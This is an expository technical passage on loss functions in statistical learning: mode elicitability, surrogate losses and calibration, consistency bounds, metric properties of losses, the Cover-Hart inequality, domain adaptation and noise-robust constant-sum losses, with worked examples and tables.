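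The mode of a continuous distribution is the value at which its density peaks. As the window shrinks, the midpoint of the modal interval approaches the mode. Suppose a waiting time of y hours has density e^(−y), so its mean is one hour and its mode is 0. The interval of length 2ε most likely to contain the wait runs from 0 to 2ε, so the best prediction under the window loss is its midpoint, ε. With ε at half an hour, the prediction is half an hour and is within ε of the actual wait 63% of the time. With ε at three minutes, the prediction is three minutes, which is much closer to the mode but is within ε of the actual wait only 9.5% of the time.

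The estimate becomes noisy when the window is narrow, because few outcomes fall in it. Dearborn and Frongillo (2020), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, discuss a simulation that Heinrich published in 2014. Heinrich drew samples from a density with two peaks of different heights and ran 1,000 trials for each of six half-widths between 0.001 and 0.5. At every half-width, the estimate landed closer to the higher peak than to the lower one in 438 or fewer of the 1,000 trials, which is worse than choosing a peak at random. The success rate fell further for half-widths below 0.1. Dearborn and Frongillo add that the true modal interval lay very near the higher peak when the window was small enough, so the errors came from estimating that interval from a sample. In their own illustration, even 10,000 data points sometimes led to the wrong peak.

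### No loss elicits the mode

Heinrich proved in 2014 that the mode of a continuous outcome is not elicitable when any density is possible, so no loss can estimate it without a window. This is surprising because the mode passes the mixture test that the variance failed. If two densities both peak at 5, any mixture of them also peaks at 5. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler, 2021) describes the mode as the first known quantity that passes this test but has no strictly consistent loss.

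The 2014 proof assumes that some loss is strictly consistent for the mode, then uses a very thin peak to derive a contradiction. If a density peaks at 3, predicting 3 has a lower expected loss than predicting 8. Adding a spike at 8, twice as high as the old peak but so narrow that it holds only a millionth of the probability, moves the mode to 8, so predicting 8 should now have the lower expected loss. But such a rare event hardly changes the expected loss of either prediction, and if the spike is narrow enough, predicting 3 still has the lower expected loss, which contradicts the assumption.

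Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler doubted that this mattered much in applied work, where it is usually reasonable to assume that the density is continuous or has a single peak. A density with a single peak cannot have a hidden spike elsewhere. They therefore asked whether the mode is elicitable for continuous densities with only one local maximum, which was then an open problem, and proved that it is not.

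Their proof uses densities that are almost flat. If a density on the interval from 0 to 10 has a very slight peak at 3, a strictly consistent loss must give the prediction 3 a lower expected loss than 8. If the peak is at 8 instead, 8 must have the lower expected loss. As the peak flattens, both densities approach the uniform density, so 3 and 8 must have the same expected loss under the uniform density. The same is true for every interval that contains both 3 and 8. Comparing the interval from 0 to 10 with a slightly longer one shows that the two predictions also have the same total loss over the added outcomes. They must therefore have equal losses for almost every outcome above 8 and, by the same reasoning, below 3. A further argument with nearly flat densities covers the outcomes in between. The predictions 3 and 8 therefore have the same expected loss under every density, even when one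 of them is the mode.

The variance has no strictly consistent loss either, but one can estimate the means of Y and Y² and calculate the variance from them. Dearborn and Frongillo proved that the mode cannot be calculated in this way from any finite number of "identifiable" quantities, meaning quantities determined by an equation in expected values, as the mean is by E(Y − μ) = 0. For any k such quantities, one can take a density with more than k separate bumps of nearly equal height and adjust the heights so that all k quantities stay the same but a different bump becomes the tallest. The two densities have different modes but the same k quantities, so no formula can recover the mode from them. The result also holds for mixtures of normal distributions.

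Predicting the "most likely" value of a continuous outcome therefore requires choosing how close a prediction must be to count as a hit, and the result depends on that choice. Class labels don't require this choice. For discrete outcomes, zero-one loss is strictly consistent for the mode, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler cite a 2017 result by Gneiting that it is essentially the only such loss. By contrast, the mean and the median each have a large family of strictly consistent losses.

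### Why training rarely minimises zero-one loss

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant and predicts +1 if the total is positive. On 1,000 training examples, its error rate can only be a multiple of 0.001. A tiny change in the weights usually moves no example across the boundary, so the error rate stays the same. Most training methods follow the slope of the average loss downhill, but here the slope is zero almost everywhere, because the loss changes only in jumps, at weights where an example switches sides.

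One could instead search over all the ways a linear boundary can divide the examples. This is easy with one feature, because only the order of the examples matters, but the number of divisions grows rapidly with the number of features. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives a method guaranteed to find the linear classifier with the fewest errors. Its running time for N examples with D features grows like N^(D+1). With 1,000 examples, that is about a billion steps for two features and 10³³ for ten, up to a constant factor.

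When some linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, fast algorithms can find one. Otherwise, finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. In the worst case, even an approximate answer is hard to find. *Learning Halfspaces and Neural Networks with Random Initialization* (2015) cites a result that it is NP-hard to find a linear classifier with an error rate of at most 1/2 − ε, even on data where the best one has an error rate of at most ε. For example, if ε is 1%, finding a classifier that errs on at most 49% of cases is NP-hard even when one that errs on only 1% exists. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves a similar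 result for cases where the rule to match is only a conjunction, such as "has a fever and a cough".

These results describe the worst possible data, and real data may be much easier to learn from. They also concern algorithms that must return a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that no NP-hardness results were known for algorithms that may return any classifier, although other assumptions, some of them cryptographic, gave evidence of hardness.

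Some more precise lower bounds on running time lost their support in October 2026. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or its strong version, which state that certain logic problems need exponential time. OpenAI refuted the first hypothesis with a faster algorithm, and this also refuted the strong version, which implies the first, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) contains both kinds of result for a variant of linear classification. One, which still holds, rules out polynomial-time algorithms unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. The other is an exponential lower bound that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it no longer has a valid proof. NP-hardness results never relied on either hypothesis, and whether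 P equals NP remained open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The refutation also did not make training faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Surrogate losses

The standard way out is to train with a surrogate loss that is easier to minimise. The classifier computes a score f(x), which can be any real number, and predicts the sign of the score. The product m = y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. Zero-one loss depends only on the sign of the margin. A surrogate φ(m) replaces this step with a curve that has a useful slope. Three common choices are

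- hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), used by support vector machines;
- logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which for two classes is the same as cross-entropy;
- squared loss, (1 − m)², which equals (y − f(x))² because y is +1 or −1.

All three are convex. If the score is linear in the weights, the average loss over the training examples is then a convex function of the weights, and any local minimum is a global one. (A neural network's score is not linear in its weights, so its training problem is not convex, but the surrogate still provides a slope to follow.)

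The target of each surrogate comes from the same one-input argument as before. At an input where +1 has probability η, a score s has expected loss

η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s).

For squared loss, the best score is the mean of the label, 2η − 1, which is the probability η rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Adding 1 and halving recovers η. For logistic loss, the derivative of the expected loss is 1/(1 + e^(−s)) − η. This is zero when the score s equals the log odds, log(η/(1 − η)), from which η can also be recovered.

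For hinge loss, the expected loss between −1 and 1 is

η(1 − s) + (1 − η)(1 + s) = 1 − (2η − 1)s,

a straight line. If η is above one half, the line falls all the way to s = 1, and beyond that point the expected loss cannot fall any further. The best score is therefore +1 or −1, the label of the more probable class. In that range hinge loss equals the absolute error |y − s|, which also recovered only the more probable label in the previous section. The table includes exponential loss, e^(−m), which the AdaBoost algorithm uses.

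| Loss | Best score | η = 0.2 | η = 0.51 | η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | sign of 2η − 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Logistic | log odds | −1.39 | 0.04 | 4.60 |
| Exponential | half the log odds | −0.69 | 0.02 | 2.30 |

Every score in the table has the same sign as the Bayes classifier's prediction. Hinge loss discards the class probability, as zero-one loss does, while the other losses preserve it.

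### When a surrogate leads to the right class

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out which surrogates have this property in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. They call a loss classification-calibrated if, whenever η differs from one half, restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign makes the smallest achievable expected loss strictly larger. A convex loss φ is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative derivative there.

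The condition is enough because the expected loss has slope (2η − 1)·φ′(0) at s = 0. If η is above one half and φ′(0) is negative, this slope is negative, so a slightly positive score gives a lower expected loss than a score of zero. By convexity, no negative score can do so.

A kink at zero can prevent a convex loss from identifying the more likely class. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above. It is strictly convex and always decreasing, but the best score is exactly 0 for every η between one third and two thirds. Moving the score away from 0 in either direction initially raises the loss on one class at rate 2 and lowers it on the other at only rate 1. An input with η at 0.4 therefore gets the same score as one with η at 0.6, even though their more likely classes differ.

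Bartlett and colleagues proved that a loss is calibrated exactly when, for every distribution, any sequence of rules whose surrogate risk approaches its minimum has an error rate that approaches the Bayes risk. Some calibrated losses, such as a smooth S-shaped loss, are not convex.

In practice, training stops short of the minimum surrogate risk, so we want to know how far the error rate can be above its own minimum for a given surrogate excess risk. For squared loss, we can derive this in three steps.

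1. At an input where the score s has the wrong sign, the excess zero-one risk is |2η − 1|.
2. The excess squared risk there is (s − (2η − 1))². Since s and 2η − 1 lie on opposite sides of zero, this is at least (2η − 1)².
3. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Averaging over inputs therefore gives (excess zero-one risk)² ≤ excess squared risk.

If the excess squared risk is 0.01, the rule's error rate is at most 0.1 above the Bayes risk. This bound is attainable. If there is only one input, with η = 0.55, and the score is just below zero instead of the optimal 0.1, the squared excess is 0.01 and the zero-one excess is 0.1. An error in the score raises the error rate only where it gives the score the wrong sign. If η is 0.9 and the score is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the squared excess is also 0.01, but the predicted class is still the best one.

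Bartlett and colleagues derived the best possible bound of this kind for any calibrated loss. For hinge loss the bound is linear, so an excess hinge risk of 0.01 allows an excess error rate of at most 0.01. For logistic and exponential loss, *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) gives a bound of √2 times the square root of the excess risk, or about 0.14 for the same excess. Zhong also proved that the square root is unavoidable for smooth surrogates of this type under mild conditions. The tighter bound alone doesn't make hinge loss the better choice, because reaching an excess risk of 0.01 may take more data under one loss than under another. Bartlett and colleagues found that strictly convex losses, which don't include hinge loss, can converge faster when few inputs have class probabilities near one half.

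The bounds are also tighter for such data. If η never lies between 0.25 and 0.75, then |2η − 1| is at least 0.5. In the second step, (2η − 1)² is then at least half of |2η − 1|, so the excess zero-one risk is at most twice the excess squared risk. An excess squared risk of 0.01 now limits the excess zero-one risk to 0.02 instead of 0.1.

### Restricted sets of rules

All these guarantees assume that the learner may choose any score at every input. Take a linear score a + bx instead, and five equally likely cases:

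| Input | Number of cases | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1 | +1 |
| −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | +1 |

The score f(x) = x misclassifies only the case at −10, an error rate of 20%, and no linear score does better. But minimising hinge loss gives the constant score 1, which predicts +1 everywhere and misclassifies both cases at −1, an error rate of 40%. Zero-one loss counts the mistake at −10 once, however far it lies from the boundary, whereas f(x) = x has a hinge loss of 11 from that mistake alone, compared with a total of 4 for the constant score. Squared loss gives the score 0.105 − 0.048x, which is also positive at all three inputs, and logistic loss leads to the same predictions. All three surrogates are calibrated, yet each leads to a rule with twice the error rate of the best linear score.

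Zhong therefore argues that guarantees for unrestricted rules are not relevant to a learner with a restricted set, and derives bounds for the set in use. These are called H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the set of rules. They compare each risk with the smallest risk in the set instead of the Bayes risk. They also contain a correction for each loss, the minimizability gap. To calculate it, take the smallest risk that any single rule in the set achieves. Then subtract the average of the smallest expected losses at each input, where a different rule from the set may be used at each one. The gap is zero if one rule can do the best thing everywhere at once. For hinge loss and linear scores with a sufficiently large constant term, the bound is

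excess error within H + gap for zero-one loss ≤ excess hinge risk within H + gap for hinge loss.

In the five-case example, a linear score can fit any one input perfectly, so each gap is the smallest risk in the set, which is 0.2 for zero-one loss and 4/5 = 0.8 for hinge loss. The rule that minimises hinge loss has zero excess hinge risk, so the bound limits its excess error to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, while the actual excess is 0.2. For squared loss, where the left-hand side is squared, the gap is 0.92 and the limit is √0.92 − 0.2, or about 0.76. Both bounds are correct but not much use here. An H-consistency bound shows how much of the guarantee is lost when the set of rules fits poorly, but it doesn't make such a set safe. Zhong also notes that the gap cannot be estimated, since it depends on the unknown distribution.

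The bounds also show how limits on the weights affect the guarantee. If every feature is zero, a linear score equals its constant term. Suppose training keeps that term between −B and B, with B below 1. Then the best score at that input is B or −B, and its expected hinge loss is B·|2η − 1| lower than that of a score of zero. A smaller B therefore makes a wrong sign add less to the hinge risk, so a given excess hinge risk allows more errors. With B at 0.5, the bound doubles both the excess hinge risk and its gap. Zhong gives similar formulas for neural networks with one hidden layer, where the limit on the output weights multiplies B.

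Requiring a guarantee for unrestricted rules can also be too strict. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that lacked such a guarantee, but were consistent for the set of rules in use, sometimes performed much better than a loss that had one.

A surrogate that works for two classes can fail with more. One extension of hinge loss gives each class a score and sets the loss to max(0, 1 − lead), where the lead is the true class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If all scores are equal, the loss is always 1. Raising the first class's score by a small amount t increases the expected loss to 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t) = 1 + 0.2t. Minimising this loss therefore produces a tie instead of identifying the most probable class. Zhong proved that no useful H-consistency bound exists in general for this kind of loss with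 a convex φ, but derived bounds for a family that includes cross-entropy.

Convex surrogates can also fail when an adversary may alter each input slightly before the rule classifies it. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for a surrogate to work in this setting, which is that the average of φ(s) and φ(−s) is lower than φ(0) for some score s. No convex loss meets this condition, because the average of a convex function at two opposite points is never below its value at zero. Zhong proved that convex losses have no useful H-consistency bound in this setting for most sets of rules used in practice. A hinge-like loss capped at 1, min(1, max(0, 1 − m)), meets the condition, since the average is one half at s = 1 and the loss at zero is 1. But the cap makes the loss flat for badly misclassified examples, so the training algorithm again gets no gradient from them.

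## Should a loss be symmetric and obey the triangle inequality?

A loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome, but it doesn't have to be a distance in the mathematical sense. A distance must have four properties, including symmetry and the triangle inequality. A loss with all four has some useful guarantees, but the properties also limit what it can estimate. No smooth loss that is strictly consistent for the mean has all four, and no symmetric loss can penalize false positives and false negatives differently.

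### Four conditions and three losses

Write L(a, b) for the loss when the prediction is a and the outcome is b. The loss is a metric if, for all values a, b and c,

- L(a, b) is never negative;
- L(a, b) is zero if a = b, and only then;
- L(a, b) = L(b, a), which is symmetry;
- L(a, c) ≤ L(a, b) + L(b, c), which is the triangle inequality.

The triangle inequality requires that L(a, c) ≤ L(a, b) + L(b, c). Absolute error is the ordinary distance between two numbers, so it meets all four conditions for a metric. Zero-one loss also meets them. It could violate the triangle inequality only if the left side were 1 and the right side 0, but the right side is 0 only when all three values are equal, and then the left side is 0 too.

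Squared error meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, the triangle inequality. The squared error between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared errors between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2. Because (s + t)² is never more than 2s² + 2t², squared error does obey the inequality if we double the right side, and the example shows that no smaller factor will do. By the same argument, any loss whose square root is a metric obeys the inequality up to a factor of 2. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this argument for a family of symmetrised losses.

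Taking the square root of each squared error gives absolute error, which obeys the triangle inequality but estimates the median instead of the mean. Taking the root after averaging gives the root mean squared error, which obeys the triangle inequality as a distance between whole prediction rules. It ranks rules exactly as the mean squared error does, so it still estimates the mean.

A loss is symmetric if swapping the prediction and the outcome leaves it unchanged. If the loss depends only on the difference between the two, symmetry is equivalent to giving the same loss to overestimates and underestimates of the same size. Other symmetric losses can treat them differently. The absolute error on logarithms, |log z − log y|, is symmetric, but for an outcome of 10 it gives a loss of 0.69 to the prediction 5 and 0.41 to the prediction 15.

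Symmetry and the triangle inequality make sense only if predictions and outcomes are the same kind of thing. Logistic loss compares a score, such as 2.3, with a class label, so the prediction and the outcome can't be swapped.

### How the target limits the choice

The Bregman losses are the losses that are consistent for the mean, and squared error is the only symmetric one, up to a constant multiple. Gneiting credits this result to Savage as well. The derivative of a smooth Bregman loss with respect to the prediction z is h(z)(z − y) for some function h, where y is the outcome. Differentiating this with respect to y gives −h(z). If the loss is symmetric, differentiating in the opposite order gives −h(y). The order doesn't affect the result, so h(z) = h(y) for all values, h is constant, and the loss is a multiple of squared error. The function h must also be constant if the loss depends only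 on the difference z − y. Requiring either property of a loss that is consistent for the mean therefore leaves only squared error and rules out QLIKE, the ratio-based loss that can make differences between volatility forecasts easier to detect.

The triangle inequality excludes even squared error. An exact identity, which *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) gives for any number of dimensions, takes its place:

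L(z, y) = L(z, m) + L(m, y) + (φ′(m) − φ′(z))(y − m).

If m lies strictly between z and y and φ is strictly convex, the two factors in the last term have the same sign. The term is therefore positive, and the loss from z to y is greater than the sum of the losses from z to m and from m to y. Abdullah, Moeller and Venkatasubramanian (2011), in *Approximate Bregman near neighbors in sublinear time*, call this the reverse triangle inequality. Given any three distinct points on a line, one lies between the other two, so every Bregman loss with a strictly convex φ violates the ordinary triangle inequality on those points.

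This extra term averages to zero when m is the mean of the random outcome y, so it did not appear in the earlier formula for the expected loss.

Short distances also show that the triangle inequality fails. A smooth, strictly convex Bregman loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small. If a short step is cut into ten equal parts, the loss on each part is about a hundredth of the loss on the whole step, so the ten losses add up to about a tenth of it. Under a metric, they would have to add up to at least the loss on the whole step.

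Squared error satisfies the triangle inequality if the sum of the two smaller steps' losses is multiplied by 2, but for some Bregman losses no constant factor is enough. Under QLIKE, predicting 1 when the outcome is 10,000 has a loss of about 9,990. Predicting 1 when the outcome is 100 has a loss of about 94, as does predicting 100 when the outcome is 10,000. The first loss is about 53 times the sum of the other two, and larger numbers can make this ratio as large as one likes.

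Estimating the median does not require giving up either property. Its consistent losses have the form |g(z) − g(y)|, which is the ordinary distance between g(z) and g(y). If g is strictly increasing, the loss is zero only when z = y, so it is a metric. Estimating other quantiles requires pinball loss, which is absolute error with different weights for predicting too low and too high. It obeys the triangle inequality but is not symmetric.

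| Loss | What it estimates | Symmetric? | Triangle inequality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | most probable class | yes | yes |
| Absolute error | median | yes | yes |
| Absolute error on logarithms | median | yes | yes |
| Pinball, unequal weights | another quantile | no | yes |
| Squared error | mean | yes | up to a factor of 2 |
| QLIKE | mean | no | no |
| Absolute error ÷ outcome | median with weights 1/y | no | no |

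Any loss can be made symmetric by adding the version with prediction and outcome swapped, but this usually changes what the loss estimates. For QLIKE the sum is y/z + z/y − 2, and the best prediction is the square root of E(Y)/E(1/Y). If the outcomes 1, 4 and 10 are equally likely, that is 3.3, while QLIKE itself gives the mean, 5. *Neural Bregman Divergences for Distance Learning* (2022) describes a symmetrised form with two extra squared terms, and the square root of the whole expression always obeys the triangle inequality. This suits learning distances between objects, where there is no conditional mean to preserve.

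In such applications the triangle inequality saves computation. Suppose a program is searching for the database item closest to a query, and the query is 10 away from some reference item. Every item within 2 of the reference must then be at least 8 away from the query, so if the program has already found an item at a distance of 5, it can skip the whole group. This reasoning fails when the distance is a Bregman loss. Abdullah and colleagues found that the square root of such a loss satisfies a weaker inequality when the data stay within a bounded range. If this square root is used as the distance, the distances from a query to two items differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the items. They used this inequality to construct search methods with guaranteed accuracy for Bregman losses that are sums over the coordinates.

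### Predicting from one past outcome

The best-known benefit of a metric loss for prediction is a guarantee about learning from very little data. *On the Cover-Hart Inequality* (Gneiting, 2018) presents it as a game. Alice may draw as many past outcomes as she likes before she predicts the next one, so she can reach the Bayes risk. Bob sees one past outcome and repeats it as his prediction. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in the 1960s that Bob's risk is at most twice Alice's under zero-one loss, and Cover later extended the result to every metric.

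The proof has three steps. Let Y be the outcome Bob saw and Y′ the one he has to predict, drawn independently from the same distribution.

1. For any fixed value m, the triangle inequality gives L(Y, Y′) ≤ L(Y, m) + L(m, Y′).
2. The average of L(m, Y′) is the risk of always predicting m. In L(Y, m), however, the random outcome stands in the place of the prediction. Symmetry lets us swap the two, and since Y and Y′ have the same distribution, this term also averages to the risk of predicting m.
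3. Bob's risk is therefore at most twice the risk of predicting m. Choosing m to make that risk as small as possible gives twice the Bayes risk.

Squared error satisfies the same inequality, although it is not a metric. The difference between two independent outcomes has mean zero and twice the variance of one outcome, so Bob's risk is 2·Var(Y), twice the Bayes risk of Var(Y). Gneiting proves the inequality for a wider family, the continuous negative definite kernels, which includes |z − y| raised to any power up to 2. The table applies the inequality to the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10.

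| Loss | Bayes risk | Risk from one past outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 14.4 | 28.8 | 2 |
| Absolute error | 2.8 | 3.84 | 1.37 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 |

Symmetry is not enough without the triangle inequality. For example, if the loss is the cube of the absolute error and a fair coin gives 0 or 1, predicting one half always has a loss of 0.125, which is the Bayes risk. Bob predicts 0 or 1 and is wrong half the time, with a loss of 1, so his risk is 0.5, four times the Bayes risk.

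The triangle inequality is also not enough without symmetry. Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 100, a false alarm has a loss of 1, and half of all patients are ill. The triangle inequality holds automatically with only two classes, because any intermediate class must be one of the endpoints. Alice always predicts illness, so her risk is 0.5. Bob misses an illness in a quarter of patients and raises a false alarm in another quarter, so his risk is 25.25, about 50 times hers. As illness becomes nearly certain, the ratio approaches 101.

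Gneiting left open whether any asymmetric loss satisfies the inequality for every distribution. A short calculation rules it out. Let the outcome be b with a small probability p and a otherwise. Always predicting a has a risk of p·L(a, b), so the Bayes risk is no larger. Bob's risk is p(1 − p)·(L(a, b) + L(b, a)). If this is at most twice the Bayes risk for every p, then

(1 − p)·(L(a, b) + L(b, a)) ≤ 2·L(a, b).

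As p approaches zero, this becomes L(b, a) ≤ L(a, b). Swapping a and b gives the opposite inequality, so the two losses must be equal. This guarantee therefore requires symmetry but not the triangle inequality.

The result also applies separately at each input. A nearest-neighbour rule predicts the outcome of the most similar past case. With enough data, that case is usually so similar that its outcome is almost a fresh draw from the new case's conditional distribution. Under mild conditions, the rule's risk therefore approaches a limit of at most twice the Bayes risk, even though the rule never estimates a mean, a median or a probability.

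Gneiting suggests this explains why competing forecasts often have similar scores, as in the Netflix contest for predicting film ratings. If one forecaster's average loss is more than double another's, the two may have had different information, though a forecaster can also do arbitrarily badly by misusing good information.

### Learning on one population and predicting for another

Metric losses also help when a learner trains on one population and predicts for another. For example, it may have inputs and outcomes for patients at one hospital but only inputs for patients at a second. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) bounds the risk on the second population when the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

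Call the training population Q and the new one P. Write L_P(f, g) for the average loss on P when the rule f predicts and the function g supplies the outcome, and L_Q(f, g) for the same average on Q. Let f_P be the true outcome function on P, and let h_P and h_Q be the best rules in the allowed set for each population. For any rule h in the set,

L_P(h, f_P) ≤ L_P(h_P, f_P) + L_Q(h, h_Q) + L_Q(h_Q, h_P) + disc(P, Q).

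The last term, the discrepancy, is the largest difference between L_P and L_Q over all pairs of rules in the set. Because it compares rules with each other rather than with outcomes, a learner can estimate it from inputs alone.

The proof starts with the triangle inequality, which bounds L_P(h, f_P) by L_P(h, h_P) + L_P(h_P, f_P). Replacing L_P(h, h_P) with L_Q(h, h_P) adds at most the discrepancy. A second use of the triangle inequality bounds L_Q(h, h_P) by L_Q(h, h_Q) + L_Q(h_Q, h_P). No step swaps a prediction with an outcome, so the proof also works for pinball loss.

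Suppose the loss is zero-one and the best rule for the second hospital errs on 5% of its patients. The trained rule disagrees with the best rule for the first hospital on 2% of that hospital's patients, and the two best rules disagree on 3% of those patients. If the discrepancy is 4 percentage points, the trained rule errs on at most 14% of patients at the second hospital. In practice, calculating this figure requires outcomes from the second hospital, because the 5% and the 3% both depend on them. The bound is useful for understanding what successful transfer depends on, but it does not certify a particular rule.

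With squared error, the bound can fail. Suppose the allowed rules are constants between 0 and 1, the outcome is always 0 in the training population and 2 in the new one, and the inputs have the same distribution in both. The trained rule predicts 0, which is best for the training population, and the best allowed rule for the new population predicts 1. Under squared error, the trained rule has a loss of 4 on the new population, but the bound is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. Under absolute error, the loss and the bound are both 2. Using root mean squared error throughout, including in the discrepancy, restores the bound.

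Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, make the benefit clearer by proving one bound without these properties and another with them. The first depends on how much the two populations differ in inputs and outcomes together, which a learner without new outcomes cannot estimate. With symmetry and the triangle inequality, only the difference in inputs remains, plus a constant. For losses between 0 and 1 their result is

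risk on P − risk on Q ≤ √(D/2) + λ.

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two input distributions, which measures how much they differ and is zero when they are identical. The constant λ is the smallest sum of the two risks that a single allowed rule can achieve. If D is 0.02 and λ is 0.04, the risk rises by at most 0.14. This proof does need symmetry, because it compares two rules by comparing each with the outcome, and one of those terms has the outcome in the place of a prediction.

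That comparison can make the bound loose. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution in both populations, and the set contains a single rule, which errs on 10% of cases in each. The bound of Mansour and colleagues gives 10%, the true value. Wang and Mao's gives 30%, because λ alone is 20%. Mansour and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier bound of this form by Ben-David and colleagues.

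### Random label errors and a second meaning of "symmetric"

In research on mislabelled data, "symmetric" means something different. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) calls a loss for k classes symmetric if its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant C for every prediction. We can call these constant-sum losses to avoid confusion.

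A loss can also be called symmetric if, for any prediction, its values over all k possible labels add up to the same constant. Zero-one loss meets this condition because any predicted class is right for one label and wrong for the other k − 1, so the sum is always k − 1. Absolute error on predicted probabilities does too. If a classifier gives the true class probability p, the absolute errors over all classes add up to 2(1 − p), and researchers usually drop the 2. Summing the resulting loss over the possible labels again gives k − 1. Squared error doesn't meet the condition, although it stays the same when the prediction and target are swapped. With two classes and probability p for the first, its values for the two labels add up to a multiple of p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 at p = 1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5.

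Constant-sum losses tolerate random labelling errors. Suppose each training label is wrong with probability ν, and every wrong class is then equally likely. For a prediction with loss L on the true label, the losses on the wrong labels add up to C − L. The expected loss on the noisy label is therefore (1 − ν)L + ν(C − L)/(k − 1), and averaging over all cases gives

noisy risk = (1 − νk/(k − 1)) · clean risk + νC/(k − 1).

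With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the noisy risk is 0.56 times the clean risk plus a constant, so the same rule minimizes both, whichever set of rules the learner chooses from. This holds as long as the share of wrong labels, ν, is below (k − 1)/k for k classes, or 90% for ten. At 90%, every label is equally likely whatever the true class, so the labels contain no information about it.

The guarantee weakens when errors are less regular. If the error rate varies between inputs, Ghosh and colleagues show that training still picks the best clean rule if that rule's clean risk is zero. Otherwise, the chosen rule's clean risk can exceed the best possible risk, but only by a limited factor. With ten classes and error rates up to 40%, it could be as high as 0.09 when the best possible risk is 0.05. If the errors depend on the class, as when annotators mistake cats for dogs, the guarantee requires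 a clean risk of zero, and each class must receive its correct label more often than any particular wrong one. No single loss can exceed C/(k − 1) either, a condition that zero-one loss and absolute error meet.

With unlimited data and an unrestricted set of rules, uniform label errors would do little harm under any calibrated loss. If one of two classes has probability 0.7 and 20% of labels are flipped, its probability among the noisy labels is 0.62, so it is still the more probable class. Constant-sum losses have an advantage when the set of rules is restricted. In practice they can also help with large neural networks, which can memorise the wrong labels in a finite sample.

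Tolerance to noise has a price, which is easy to derive for two classes. If the positive class has probability p, and a prediction has loss A on a positive label and C − A on a negative one, its expected loss is

pA + (1 − p)(C − A) = (2p − 1)A + (1 − p)C.

For every p above one half, the best prediction is the one with the smallest A, whether p is 0.51 or 0.99. Like zero-one loss, a constant-sum loss identifies the more probable class but does not estimate its probability.

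The losses can also be hard to train with. Suppose a softmax network gives the labelled class probability p. The gradient with respect to that class's score has size 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under absolute error. Once the network has learned the classes, the extra factor of p helps, because a wrong label usually has a small p and so changes the network little. But at the start of training with 100 classes, every label has a p of about 0.01, so the gradient is about 0.01 under absolute error and 0.99 under cross-entropy.

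Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, look for constant-sum losses that train better. They take any loss and subtract its average over the classes, which always leaves a constant-sum loss. Doing this to squared error on probabilities gives a loss equivalent to absolute error. Doing it to cross-entropy gives the average score of all classes minus the score of the labelled class, which they call the multi-class unhinged loss. They prove that, apart from constants, this is the only nontrivial convex constant-sum loss that treats all classes alike and never increases as the labelled class's score rises. The main reason is that convex functions can add up to a constant only if each is a straight line or plane.

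The unhinged loss has no lower limit, so they rescale the scores to keep training stable. They also combine it with absolute error in a loss called α-MAE. The table gives percentage accuracy on two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The error rates are the rates of uniform errors in the training labels.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, no added errors | 40% wrong | 80% wrong | CIFAR-100, no added errors | 40% wrong | 80% wrong |
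|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 |
| Absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| Unhinged | 93.0 | 86.2 | 50.5 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 21.0 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 |

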